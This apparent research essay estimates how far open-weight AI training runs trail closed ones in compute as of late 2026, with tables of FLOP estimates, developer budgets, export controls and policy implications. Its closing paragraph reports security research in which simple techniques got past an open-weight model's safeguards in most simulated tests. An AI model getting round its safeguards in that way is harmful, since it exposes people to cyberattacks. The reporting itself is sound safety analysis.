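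Moonshot AI also claims that K3 has about 2.5 times the overall scaling efficiency of K2, meaning that it gets more ability out of each unit of compute. If so, a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with K3's methods would produce about as capable a model as a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP with K2's. This is the company's own comparison with its earlier model, and the efficiency gain doesn't change how many operations the run took.

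### The other 2026 releases

Epoch AI lists Z.ai's GLM-5 (February 2026) and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) as open-weight but has no compute figure for either. One can still test whether models like these are likely to have passed a given level, by asking how much text they would have needed:

| Active parameters | Example | Tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Tokens to reach 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
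| 17 billion | Qwen 3.5 Plus | 98 trillion | 373 trillion |
| 32 billion | Kimi K2.5 | 52 trillion | 198 trillion |
| 49 billion | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34 trillion | 129 trillion |
| 104 billion | Kimi K3 | 16 trillion | 61 trillion |

No model in this section is known to have trained on more than about 40 trillion tokens. Kimi K2.6 would therefore be below 10²⁵ FLOP if it has the same 32 billion active parameters as K2.5 and its additional training was modest. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus, the hosted version of a model with 397 billion parameters, would have taken 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it trained on 36 trillion tokens, as Qwen3 did.

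Estimating compute for the GLM-5 series requires one more assumption, the share of parameters that are active. The online magazine gmagazine gives a total of 744 billion parameters for GLM-5.2, which it ranks first among open-weight models before K3. If GLM-5.2 activates the same share of its parameters as the large mixture-of-experts models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, 3.1% to 5.5%, it has 23 to 41 billion active parameters. Pretraining on 15 to 36 trillion tokens would then take between 2 × 10²⁴ and 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The top of that range is close to the figure for V4 Pro, and the model would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP only if it activated an unusually large share of its parameters or trained on an unusually large amount of text.

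Based on these figures, K3 is the only Chinese open-weight model that clearly passed 10²⁵ FLOP, and V4 Pro used almost exactly that much. Neither is likely to have reached the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.

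## How large is the compute lag in late 2026?

In late November 2026 the largest open-weight training run is probably still Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released 28 months ago. xAI's Grok 4, the largest closed run with a published estimate, used about 13 times as much compute, which converts to a lag of 19 months. That figure is closer to a minimum than a best guess, because closed developers passed Llama 3.1 405B's training compute about three years ago and Epoch AI has no compute estimate for any closed model from 2026.

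### Which open-weight run is the largest?

Five models with public weights took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP or more:

| Run | Weights published | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Operation count |
| Grok 2 (xAI) | August 2025 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | Chips, training time, company statements |
| Mistral Large 2 (Mistral AI) | July 2024 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Cost, cluster details, test scores |
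| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | Operation count with a guessed amount of text |
| Nemotron-4 340B (Nvidia) | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Operation count |

Grok 2 comes closest to Meta's model in training compute. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, first offered it as a closed model in August 2024 and published the weights a year later (Çıtak, 2025, *xAI open sources Grok 2.5 model on Hugging Face*). Musk called it Grok 2.5, but The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* explains that the downloadable model is Grok 2. Llama's estimated compute is only 27% higher than Grok 2's, and a hardware estimate can easily be off by that much. If xAI's chips ran at 50% of peak rather than the 39% the estimate assumes, Grok 2 would be the largest open-weight run. The lag would hardly change, because the two runs are close in size.

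Kimi K3's compute is harder to estimate because Moonshot AI has not disclosed the amount of training text. It published the model's weights on 27 July 2026 (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*), but Nvidia, which hosts the model, lists the amount of training text as "Undisclosed". K3 would have needed about 61 trillion tokens to match Llama 3.1 405B's pretraining compute, and even 80 trillion would bring it only to 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of Grok 4's compute.

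Alibaba could also come near the record. Interconnects reported in July 2026 that the company had announced Qwen 3.8, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, and promised open weights, although it had usually kept its largest models behind an API. If Qwen 3.8 activates 3.1% to 5.5% of its parameters per token, as the large DeepSeek and Moonshot AI models do, and was trained on 36 trillion tokens like Qwen3, its training took 1.6 to 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would put it among the five in the table, but with less compute than Llama.

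Publishing Grok 3's weights would greatly reduce the lag, because Epoch AI estimates that the model was trained with twelve times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. When xAI published Grok 2's weights in August 2025, Musk said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. In February 2026 he answered "Yes" on X to a question about opening it, and TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) treated the answer as confirmation. In July 2026 xAI released the source code of its programming assistant, Grok Build, as Infobae's *Elon Musk libera la herramienta de programación de Grok* (2026) describes, but that code contains no model weights. There is no sign that xAI has published Grok 3's weights, so the calculations below count it as closed.

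Meta nearly broke its own open-weight record with Llama 4 Behemoth, which Epoch AI listed in 2025 at a preliminary 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP while the model was still in training. Meta appears never to have published it, and Muse Spark, its flagship of April 2026, is available only through an API. If Meta had published Behemoth, the open-weight record would be 1.4 times higher than it is now, slightly above the estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

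Most other recent models from outside China are far smaller. The Korean model in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) has 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active, and its developers planned to train it for about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips, or 3.1 billion chip-seconds. A B200 can do roughly 2.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so at 30% to 50% of peak the run comes to between 2 and 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a tenth of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute or less, too little to be the largest open-weight run whatever the model's licence.

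The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models separate from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, has roughly 379 billion parameters but activates only 23.6 billion per token, fewer than the family's dense 32B model uses. It would have needed to train on about 270 trillion tokens to match Llama's training compute.

Inkling, from the American start-up Thinking Machines, has no compute figure. Thinking Machines released it on 15 July 2026 and used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of its early post-training data, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Interconnects called it strong but not in K3's class, which is weak evidence about its compute.

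Nvidia and Mistral AI have the resources to beat their 2024 runs, but the mixture-of-experts design makes them unlikely to set a record without aiming for one. A new Nemotron or Mistral Large with 50 billion active parameters would need about 127 trillion tokens to pass Llama 3.1 405B in training compute. Setting the record would require a much denser model or far more compute in later phases such as reinforcement learning.

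### The closed side stops in 2025

These are the closed runs that matter for the comparison, with Epoch AI's estimates:

| Closed run | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 12 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ from test scores, 1.2 to 5.6 × 10²⁶ from hardware | 1.7, or 3.2 to 15 |
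| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 3.9 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 13 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 |

On these figures, Grok 4 is the largest closed run by a small margin, and GPT-4.5 would exceed it at the top of the hardware range. The figure for Claude Opus 4 is little more than an extrapolation from an earlier Claude model. Epoch AI started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assumed that Anthropic had scaled up from there, and arrived at 0.5 to 2 × 10²⁶ for Opus 4.

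A newer flagship model does not always use more training compute. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, despite their order in the table. Compared with GPT-5 alone, Llama 3.1 405B would be only about four months behind, but Grok 4 still holds the compute record for closed models.

The table has no entry for 2026 because Epoch AI gives no compute figures for that year's closed models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses, included no update on the open-closed gap in training compute through 18 November 2026.

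The rumoured size of Anthropic's Mythos doesn't pin down its training compute closely enough to measure the lag. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) repeats a rumour that Mythos has 10 trillion parameters and says other American laboratories are working on models of that size. Suppose such a model trained on 33 trillion tokens, like DeepSeek V4 Pro. If it activated the same share of its parameters as Kimi K3, pretraining took 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a seventh of Grok 4's compute. If it used all 10 trillion parameters for every token, pretraining took 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, four times Grok 4's compute.

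Enough chips exist for a much larger closed run, though most of them are used for other work. If the closed record had grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, it would now be about 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A run of that size over 100 days, at 40% utilisation, would need the equivalent of 1.3 million H100s. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped Google-designed TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s, by Epoch AI's count.

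In the same series, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, half the pace of the largest training runs. Runs can't outgrow the supply of chips forever, so the closed record may be smaller than their past growth implies. If the closed record grew only 2.5-fold a year after Grok 4, it would now be about 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. It could be anywhere from 13 to 120 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. The lower figure holds only if nobody has released a model trained with more compute than Grok 4 in sixteen months.

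### The lag by each measure

**Compute ratio.** Dividing 5.0 × 10²⁶ by 3.8 × 10²⁵ gives 13.2. At fivefold growth a year, that converts to

12 × ln 13.2 / ln 5 = 19 months

or 22 months at fourfold growth and 17 at sixfold. If the closed record has in fact grown to 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the conversion at fivefold growth gives 29 months, and at 4.6 × 10²⁷ it gives 36.

The backward-looking lag was seven months when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, measured from the release of Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Nobody has raised the open-weight compute record since, so the lag is now nearly 36 months.

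The newer open-weight models used less training compute, so their lags on release day are longer. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The first closed run at least that large was GPT-4, so the lag is 34 months. K3's compute is almost exactly equal to the estimate for GPT-4. Its lag is 40 months if it was no larger than GPT-4, and 32 months if it was clearly larger, because the first closed run of at least that size would then be Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

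These numbers are a poor guide to how good K3 is. Epoch AI gives the original GPT-4 a score of 126 on its capabilities index, and scaling01 calculated a preliminary 155.5 for K3, which places it four to five months behind the best American models. The 30-point gap between GPT-4 and K3 is roughly twice the gap between GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1. If the compute estimates are right, Moonshot AI achieved this with a training run about the same size as GPT-4's.

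**Forward-looking lag.** This one is finished for some closed runs and still open for others:

| Closed run | First open-weight run at least as large | Forward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B | 16 months |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B | 8 months |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, December 2023 | none | nearly 36 months so far |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 2 months |
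| Grok 3, February 2025 | none | 21 months so far |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | none | 16 months so far |

A single Meta release in July 2024 ended all three of the finished lags, which average about nine months. That average doesn't describe 2026, because all the other lags are still running. The wait for an open-weight run to match Gemini 1.0 Ultra's compute is already more than twice as long as the wait to match GPT-4's. The Gemini wait also equals the backward-looking lag as counted today, because both start with the first closed model trained with more compute than any open-weight model to date.

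The Gemini row depends on uncertain compute estimates for Google's run and Grok 2. If Google's run was 2.2 times smaller than Epoch AI estimates, Llama 3.1 405B matched it after seven months, and the first closed run that no open-weight run has matched came much later. Grok 2 could also have matched Google's run, in August 2025, if Google's run was modestly smaller and Grok 2's modestly larger than estimated.

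**Trend lag.** The open-weight trend line no longer gives a plausible estimate. A line through the six open-weight records from LLaMA 65B to Llama 3.1 405B rises 17-fold a year. Extending it to November 2026 gives an open-weight run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, forty times the compute of Grok 4. In his comparison of Chinese and American capabilities, scaling01 prefers fitted lines because they treat both sides alike, but concedes that they hide breaks in a trend, and the break is the main development here.

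The largest open-weight release of the year was Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 (3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP), Grok 2 in 2025 (3.0 × 10²⁵) and probably K3 in 2026 (about 2 × 10²⁵). Grok 2 was a 2024 model that xAI had already replaced by the time it released the weights. These figures are too imprecise to prove a decline, but they certainly don't show fivefold growth.

The trend line for the largest closed runs can still be used to estimate the lag. Drawn through GPT-4 with fivefold growth a year, it reaches Llama's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in July 2023, 40 months ago. Assuming fourfold or sixfold growth moves that date by less than a month, because the line reaches Llama's compute so soon after GPT-4.

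The same data give lags of both 19 and 40 months because the 19-month figure comes from the ratio between Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 4, which treats Grok 4 as if xAI had released it today. Grok 4 is 16 months old, and it was already about four months below the trend line when it came out. Adding 19, 16 and 4 gives 39, and rounding accounts for the rest. The 19 months therefore measure how far open-weight models trail the closed frontier of July 2025, and they are the right figure for today only if closed developers have not increased the compute of their largest runs since then.

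The most defensible single figure for the lag is three years. This is how long ago the largest closed training runs used as much compute as the largest open-weight runs do now, and calculating it doesn't require a compute estimate for any 2026 model.

### How far the answer moves

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Its last column counts the months since a closed run first reached the open-weight record.

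| Assumption | Ratio to the largest closed run | Ratio in months, at 5× a year | Months since closed runs reached this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 13 | 19 | 36 |
| No non-commercial licences | 13 | 19 | 36 |
| Only unrestricted licences (Kimi K2.5) | 86 | 33 | 44 |
| No Meta models | 17 | 21 | 36 |
| No xAI models on either side | 3.9 | 10 | 36 |
| All closed estimates three times too high | 4.4 | 11 | 21 |
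| All closed estimates three times too low | 39 | 27 | 44 |
| xAI publishes Grok 3's weights now | 1.1 | under 1 | 21 |

Excluding models with non-commercial licences removes Mistral Large 2, which doesn't hold the record. Grok 2 is a borderline case. According to The Decoder, its licence allows free use for research and non-commercial projects, requires commercial users to follow xAI's guidelines, and forbids using it to train other large models. Excluding Grok 2 as well doesn't change the record.

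Counting only models with unrestricted licences excludes Llama 3.1 405B and K3. K3's licence requires companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot AI once their revenue passes $20 million in twelve months (Willison, 2026). Lv calls it a modified MIT licence, but Willison notes that the text has dropped that name. Among the models with a compute figure in Epoch AI's 2026 list, the largest run marked as unrestricted is Kimi K2.5. Including Nemotron-4 340B, which Nvidia published under its own permissive licence, lowers the ratio to 28 and the converted lag to 25 months.

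Excluding Meta changes the lag much less than it did in July 2024, when it lengthened the lag from two months to between six and eight. The next-largest open-weight run is now only a fifth smaller, so excluding Meta adds two months. Excluding xAI's open-weight release as well lowers the open-weight record to about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and raises the lag to 24 months. Several open-weight runs are now just below the record, which makes the lag estimate robust to excluding any one developer.

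The 19-month figure depends heavily on what xAI has said about its own runs. Without Grok 3 and Grok 4, the largest closed run with a central estimate is Claude Opus 4, and the ratio drops to 3.9. Using the hardware estimates for GPT-4.5 instead gives a lag of 9 to 20 months. The three-year figure doesn't depend on xAI.

If the closed estimates are off by a factor of three, the ratio-based lag changes by about eight months in either direction. For Grok 4, only an overestimate is plausible, because the chip-hours Epoch AI attributes to the run are too few for a run three times larger. At 30% utilisation, the lag is 14 months.

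The same error has a larger effect on the date when closed developers passed Llama. If every closed estimate is three times too high, neither Gemini 1.0 Ultra nor GPT-4o used as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, and Grok 3 was the first closed run to do so, 21 months ago. If every estimate is three times too low, GPT-4 had already used more compute than Llama 44 months ago. Assuming a uniform error is a severe test because Epoch AI estimated these models by different methods, but the estimates based on test scores share reference models and could err in the same direction.

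If Musk keeps his promise to publish Grok 3's weights, the ratio of closed to open-weight compute will fall to about 1.09, because Grok 4's estimated training compute is only 9% higher than Grok 3's. But Grok 3 will be 21 months old when its weights are released. The ratio will make it look as if open-weight developers have caught up, when xAI will only have released an old model.

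## What determines how much compute open-weight developers spend on a run?

Money and chips limit most open-weight developers, but within those limits they choose how large a run to do. The companies that could most easily exceed Llama 3.1 405B's training compute mostly keep their largest models closed. The evidence is strongest on money, because two Chinese developers had to disclose their finances when they listed shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

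### Research budgets

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) each spent on research compute with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. MiniMax is a Shanghai company that makes language, video and speech models. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each run by converting its FLOP into chip-hours, priced at $1.50 to $3.00 each. They matched each spending period to the models released one quarter later.

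| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share on final runs | Final runs, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Zhipu AI | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. MiniMax's share looks higher partly because of its video generator, Hailuo 02, which cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. That is a lower bound, because the total still includes video research, which nobody outside MiniMax can subtract. Zhipu AI's total covers only the compute it bought from other companies, so its true share is probably a little lower than 12%. These are shares of spending. Final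 runs take a larger share of the FLOP, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

Under the same assumptions, matching Meta's record of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $100 million. This estimate uses the middle of each range (23% utilisation and $2.12 per chip-hour), at which the run takes 47 million chip-hours. The cheapest combination gives $46 million and the most expensive $213 million. The central estimate equals 70% of MiniMax's yearly spending on research compute, nearly half of Zhipu AI's, and 2% of OpenAI's. A developer that spent the usual 12% to 23% of its research compute budget on final runs would need a yearly budget of $440 million to $800 million, and would have to put all of its final-run money into one model.

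These budgets could not cover a run like Grok 4's. Its estimated 246 million chip-hours would cost about $500 million at $2 an hour, more than MiniMax and Zhipu AI together spent on research compute in the year. Epoch AI's Anson Ho estimates that Anthropic's total compute spending in 2025, which includes the compute used to serve customers, was over ten times that of the two Chinese companies combined, and that OpenAI spent even more.

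Open-weight developers' budgets are growing, but much more slowly than the compute used in the largest closed runs. MiniMax's research and development costs, which include salaries, rose from $189 million in 2024 to $253 million in 2025, according to Jiemian's *MiniMax revenue jumps 159% in first results since IPO*. Zhipu AI's rose by 45%, to 3.18 billion yuan (about $440 million). If the compute used in Zhipu's runs grew 45% a year while that of the largest closed runs grew fivefold, Zhipu would fall about nine months further behind every year.

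Investors have since offered far more money. Zhipu AI's listing raised about HK$5 billion ($640 million) before costs, and MiniMax expected to raise about $490 million after costs and spend some 90% of it on research (Liao, 2025, *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut*). In June 2026 Zhipu AI was planning to raise another 15 billion yuan in Shanghai (Caixin Global, 2026, *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion*). A month later it was seeking about $4 billion from a share sale in Hong Kong (The Standard, 2026, *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering*), which would pay for forty runs the size of Llama 3.1 405B. If the sale went through, a shortage of money no longer explains why Zhipu AI's runs are small, though it explained a good deal in 2025.

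Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that Chinese open-weight laboratories will run into funding difficulties before their closed rivals, possibly by the end of 2026, and that weaker models will follow three to nine months later. Zhipu AI's fundraising is evidence against that timing for one company, but it is little evidence about DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, which trained larger models. By the same arithmetic, pretraining Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 cost about $50 million, more than either MiniMax or Zhipu AI spent on its final runs in a whole year.

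### Chips

The United States restricts exports of the fastest AI chips to China. Nvidia designed the H800, on which DeepSeek trained V3, to comply with the limits set in 2022, but the US government banned its sale to China in 2023. In 2025 the best data-centre chip Nvidia could legally sell there was the much slower H20, which the government also blocked for several months that year. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the faster H200 to approved Chinese customers.

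These rules limit what Chinese companies can buy, but Epoch AI points out that Chinese laboratories can also rent chips through the cloud or get smuggled ones, and nobody has a good count of either.

The controls also make each operation more expensive. Denain and Wu assume that Chinese developers reach only 15% to 35% of peak speed, compared with the 30% to 50% typical of large runs elsewhere, because they consider the H800's memory and chip-to-chip links worse than the H100's. At the middle of each range, a Chinese developer would need about 1.7 times as many chip-hours for the same run. These speeds are assumptions rather than measurements, but they suggest that the export rules may partly explain why Chinese developers' budgets look small.

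Developers' own reports are mixed. In January 2025 the US government put Zhipu AI and nine of its subsidiaries on the Entity List, which bars them from buying controlled American technology without a licence. Zhipu AI told investors in its draft listing document that this had no material effect, because it had not relied on any controlled items between 2022 and mid-2025. That may be because it gets most of its compute as a service from other firms, and the statement doesn't identify the chips those firms use. Zhipu AI was also about to sell shares, which gave it a reason to play down the problem.

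A few months later, Zhipu AI reported in its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* that demand for computing power had outstripped supply since February 2026. The company had raised its API prices by 83% since the end of 2025 and still could not meet demand. Caixin Global reported that MiniMax had also raised prices for the same reason.

Both companies described a shortage of chips for serving customers, which is only indirect evidence about training. Serving and training compete for capacity, though, and Zhipu AI responded by adapting its GLM-5 model to run on Chinese-made chips, which could free more of its other capacity for training. MiniMax mentions export controls in the risk section of its draft listing document only as one of several legal complications of expanding abroad. It is more concerned about rivals with greater technical and financial resources.

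Ho expects the compute gap between American and Chinese developers to persist for at least two or three years, because of export controls and because China can't expand its own chip production fast enough. He guesses, with low confidence, that the overall gap had not changed much up to April 2026. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI, however, has suggested that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be growing.

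A developer's chips limit how much compute it can spend on a run, but it can choose to spend less than that limit, as DeepSeek did with V3. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in 54 days. If it had kept the same chips running for nine months, about the longest practical run, it would have reached 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is five times V3's compute but less than half that of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Finishing a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B in 90 days would take about 21,600 H800s at 23% utilisation.

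Export controls can't fully explain how much compute open-weight developers use, because developers outside China, including companies with plenty of chips such as OpenAI and Meta, also train small open-weight models.

### Keeping the largest run closed

The size of the largest open-weight run depends on which models developers publish as well as on how large a run they can afford. Meta is the clearest example. When it released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg published an essay arguing that open models protect users' privacy, become safer because many people examine them, and improve through the work of outside developers. Those arguments apply equally to larger models, but Meta never published Llama 4 Behemoth, and in April 2026 it released Muse Spark as a closed product.

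At about the same time, Meta was apparently planning to offer open versions of its new models "eventually", according to Epoch AI. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer with open weights, so it hasn't given up on them altogether. But the release doesn't restore Meta's 2024 policy of publishing its largest finished model, and it would affect the compute lag only if Muse Glimmer had taken more compute than Llama 3.1 405B.

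A company that sells access to its models usually loses the most by giving away its largest one. Anyone with enough chips can host a downloadable model and sell access for little more than the cost of running it, so the developer has to recover its training costs while competing with firms that had none. A small open model can still attract developers to the company's paid services. Consistent with this, Epoch AI notes that since mid-2024 Alibaba has published most of its models but kept the best ones closed. Moonshot AI has tried a compromise with Kimi K3, publishing the weights under a licence that restricts large companies that sell access to the model.

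The accounts of the two listed companies suggest why they can be more generous. Zhipu AI earned 74% of its 2025 revenue from installing models on customers' own machines, and those customers pay for installation and support as well as the model. MiniMax earned 67% from consumer products, mainly a video generator and an app for talking to virtual characters, so publishing the weights of its language models gives away little of what it sells. This may not last, because cloud access, the business that open weights undercut most directly, grew from 16% to 26% of Zhipu AI's revenue in a year.

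Developers can also become more open, as Baidu did when it abandoned its closed approach with ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek's success as a reason. In each of these cases, the company's release decision changed which runs counted as open-weight without any change in the compute it had.

### Smaller runs by choice

Some developers may want smaller runs because they want to serve users cheaply. The compute needed for both training and answering users rises with the number of active parameters, so a developer that keeps this number low also uses less compute for training, unless it trains on much more text.

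Serving can easily cost more than training. Zhipu AI reported that its models processed an average of 4.2 trillion tokens a day in November 2025. With 32 billion active parameters, the same as Kimi K2, that comes to

2 × 32 billion parameters × 4.2 trillion tokens = 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP a day

Serving this traffic would use as much compute in about 16 days as the 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI attributes to training GLM-4.5. The actual compute use is probably lower, since smaller models must have handled some of the traffic and software can reuse work on repeated text. But a dense model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would have needed thirteen times as much compute to serve the same traffic, which is a strong reason not to build one.

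MiniMax presents its small scale as a strategy. It calls its approach cost-efficient and says it adopted the mixture-of-experts design early to save computation. Its chief executive, Yan Junjie, told investors in 2026 that success in AI depends on how fast models improve, not on how much capital or computing power a company uses. The company's finances partly support the claim that its small scale is a choice. In September 2025 it had about $1.05 billion available and expected to use about $28 million a month, so it could have paid for a $100 million run with about three and a half months' spending. It is unclear whether it could have rented enough chips.

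Ho argues in Epoch AI's newsletter that a better technique narrows the gap between two developers only if it helps the one with less compute more. If both adopt it and gain equally, a tenfold gap in compute is still a tenfold gap. He considers three ways around this.

- **Inventing better methods.** Scarcity may push a small laboratory towards risky ideas that save compute, and DeepSeek has produced several good ones. But testing whether an idea works at scale takes compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Ho thinks this favours the richer laboratories if anything.
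- **Copying methods.** Academics came fairly close to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its announcement. Several laboratories followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek-R1 at about a tenth of o1's compute, though the o1 figure is a guess. But copying also works in the other direction, especially when the poorer laboratory publishes its weights, and a copier still needs months for its own run.
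- **Training on a stronger model's answers**, which people loosely call distillation. Ho finds this the most convincing. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with six times fewer tokens, partly thanks to distillation. The benefit shrinks with the size of the student, however. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions, while a student model with 32 billion parameters scored 62% and one with 1.5 billion scored 34%.

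Ho concludes that distillation may reduce the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold, and that the other two routes add little. If "several-fold" means three to six, a tenfold gap shrinks to an effective gap of 1.7 to 3.3, or four to nine months at fivefold annual growth. That is close to Lambert's (2026) estimate, in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, that open models trail closed ones in ability by about six months.

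A developer that can copy what works from others should need fewer experiments and put a larger share of its research compute into final runs. Zhipu AI's share was 12.3%, only slightly above OpenAI's 9.6%, and MiniMax's was higher mostly because of its video models. Denain and Wu call the result inconclusive, which seems right with three companies and wide error bars. The figures don't show that copying has replaced much experimenting.

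The best objection to Ho is that open models have stayed close to closed ones. Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, admits this surprised him and credits, among other things, Chinese laboratories' habit of publishing their methods and building on one another's work. Ho's comparison of rich and poor laboratories largely misses this kind of copying, because the gains circulate among the poorer ones. Lambert also gives less weight to distillation, which he expects to become less important as models gain more of their ability from their own trial and error in reinforcement learning.

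These results make Ho's estimate of the savings look a little low. They are weaker evidence about how much compute the laboratories want, because a developer that does well with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP may still have preferred to use 5 × 10²⁵.

### How to tell inability from choice

The most useful evidence is what developers do when they get more resources. Moonshot AI went from 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2 to an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ for K3 a year later, a nearly sevenfold increase that outpaced the long-run trend of the closed frontier. This suggests that K2 was small because Moonshot AI lacked the means or the confidence for a bigger run, rather than because it preferred small runs. Zhipu AI offers a cleaner test. If it received the $4 billion and its largest run of 2027 is still below 10²⁵ FLOP, something other than money held it back.

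The effects of money and chips are harder to separate, because Zhipu AI's new funds and the American decision on the H200 came within months of each other. Comparing developers inside and outside China would help. Mistral AI, which faces no American export controls on chips, used about six times as much compute for Mistral Large 2 in mid-2024 as DeepSeek did for V3 five months later. But Mistral's figure is a rough estimate, and one pair of models can't show whether chips or design caused the difference.

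Cluster disclosures would settle more, because a developer that used every chip it had for six months was at its limit, while one that used a fraction of them for two months chose the size of the run. DeepSeek published the number of chips and the training time for V3 but not how many other chips it owned. Denain and Wu's shares would also be more informative as a series over several years. A laboratory that wants a larger model and can't get more compute can still cut its experiments, so a final-run share that stays near 12% would mean that it values the experiments more than a larger model.

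On present evidence, what determines compute spending differs by company. OpenAI and Alibaba had the means to publish larger open-weight runs but chose not to. MiniMax and Zhipu AI could each have paid for one run of Llama's size in 2025, but only by giving up most of a year's experiments or spending a large part of their reserves, so it would be a stretch to call their small runs a free choice.

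## What does a compute lag tell a policymaker?

In a 2024 report quoted in TIME, Epoch AI's researchers wrote that the lag "provides a window for policymakers and AI labs to assess frontier capabilities" before open models have them. The length of that window depends on which lag one measures. Several laws also use training compute to decide which models to regulate, so the size of open-weight runs determines whether those laws cover open-weight models.

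### The argument for a window

The window matters because nobody can take back an open-weight release. As the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently gives up these controls, because others can remove the safeguards and run copies on private machines.

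The argument needs four premises:

1. The largest training runs appear first as closed models.
2. New capabilities, including dangerous ones, come with larger runs, so they also appear first in closed models.
3. Governments and laboratories study the closed models well enough to find those capabilities.
4. They can act on what they find before an open-weight model catches up.

If all four hold, a one-year lag gives policymakers a year's warning. Elizabeth Seger of Demos, a British think tank, told TIME that if the gap widens, regulators can concentrate on closed models, which are easier to regulate. If it narrows, she said, they have to consider whether and how to regulate open models, which have no central entity to hold responsible.

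Every run estimated above 10²⁶ FLOP so far has been closed, but this depends on what companies choose to release. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released for anyone to download in July 2024, may have used more training compute than any model released before it. The estimate for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra is too rough to show which of the two runs was larger. If Llama's was, nobody could study a closed model of that size before an open one was available.

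The clearest use of the window has been in computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits (programs that attack a software flaw) from start to finish without help. It restricted access to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that by September Zhipu AI's open-weight GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

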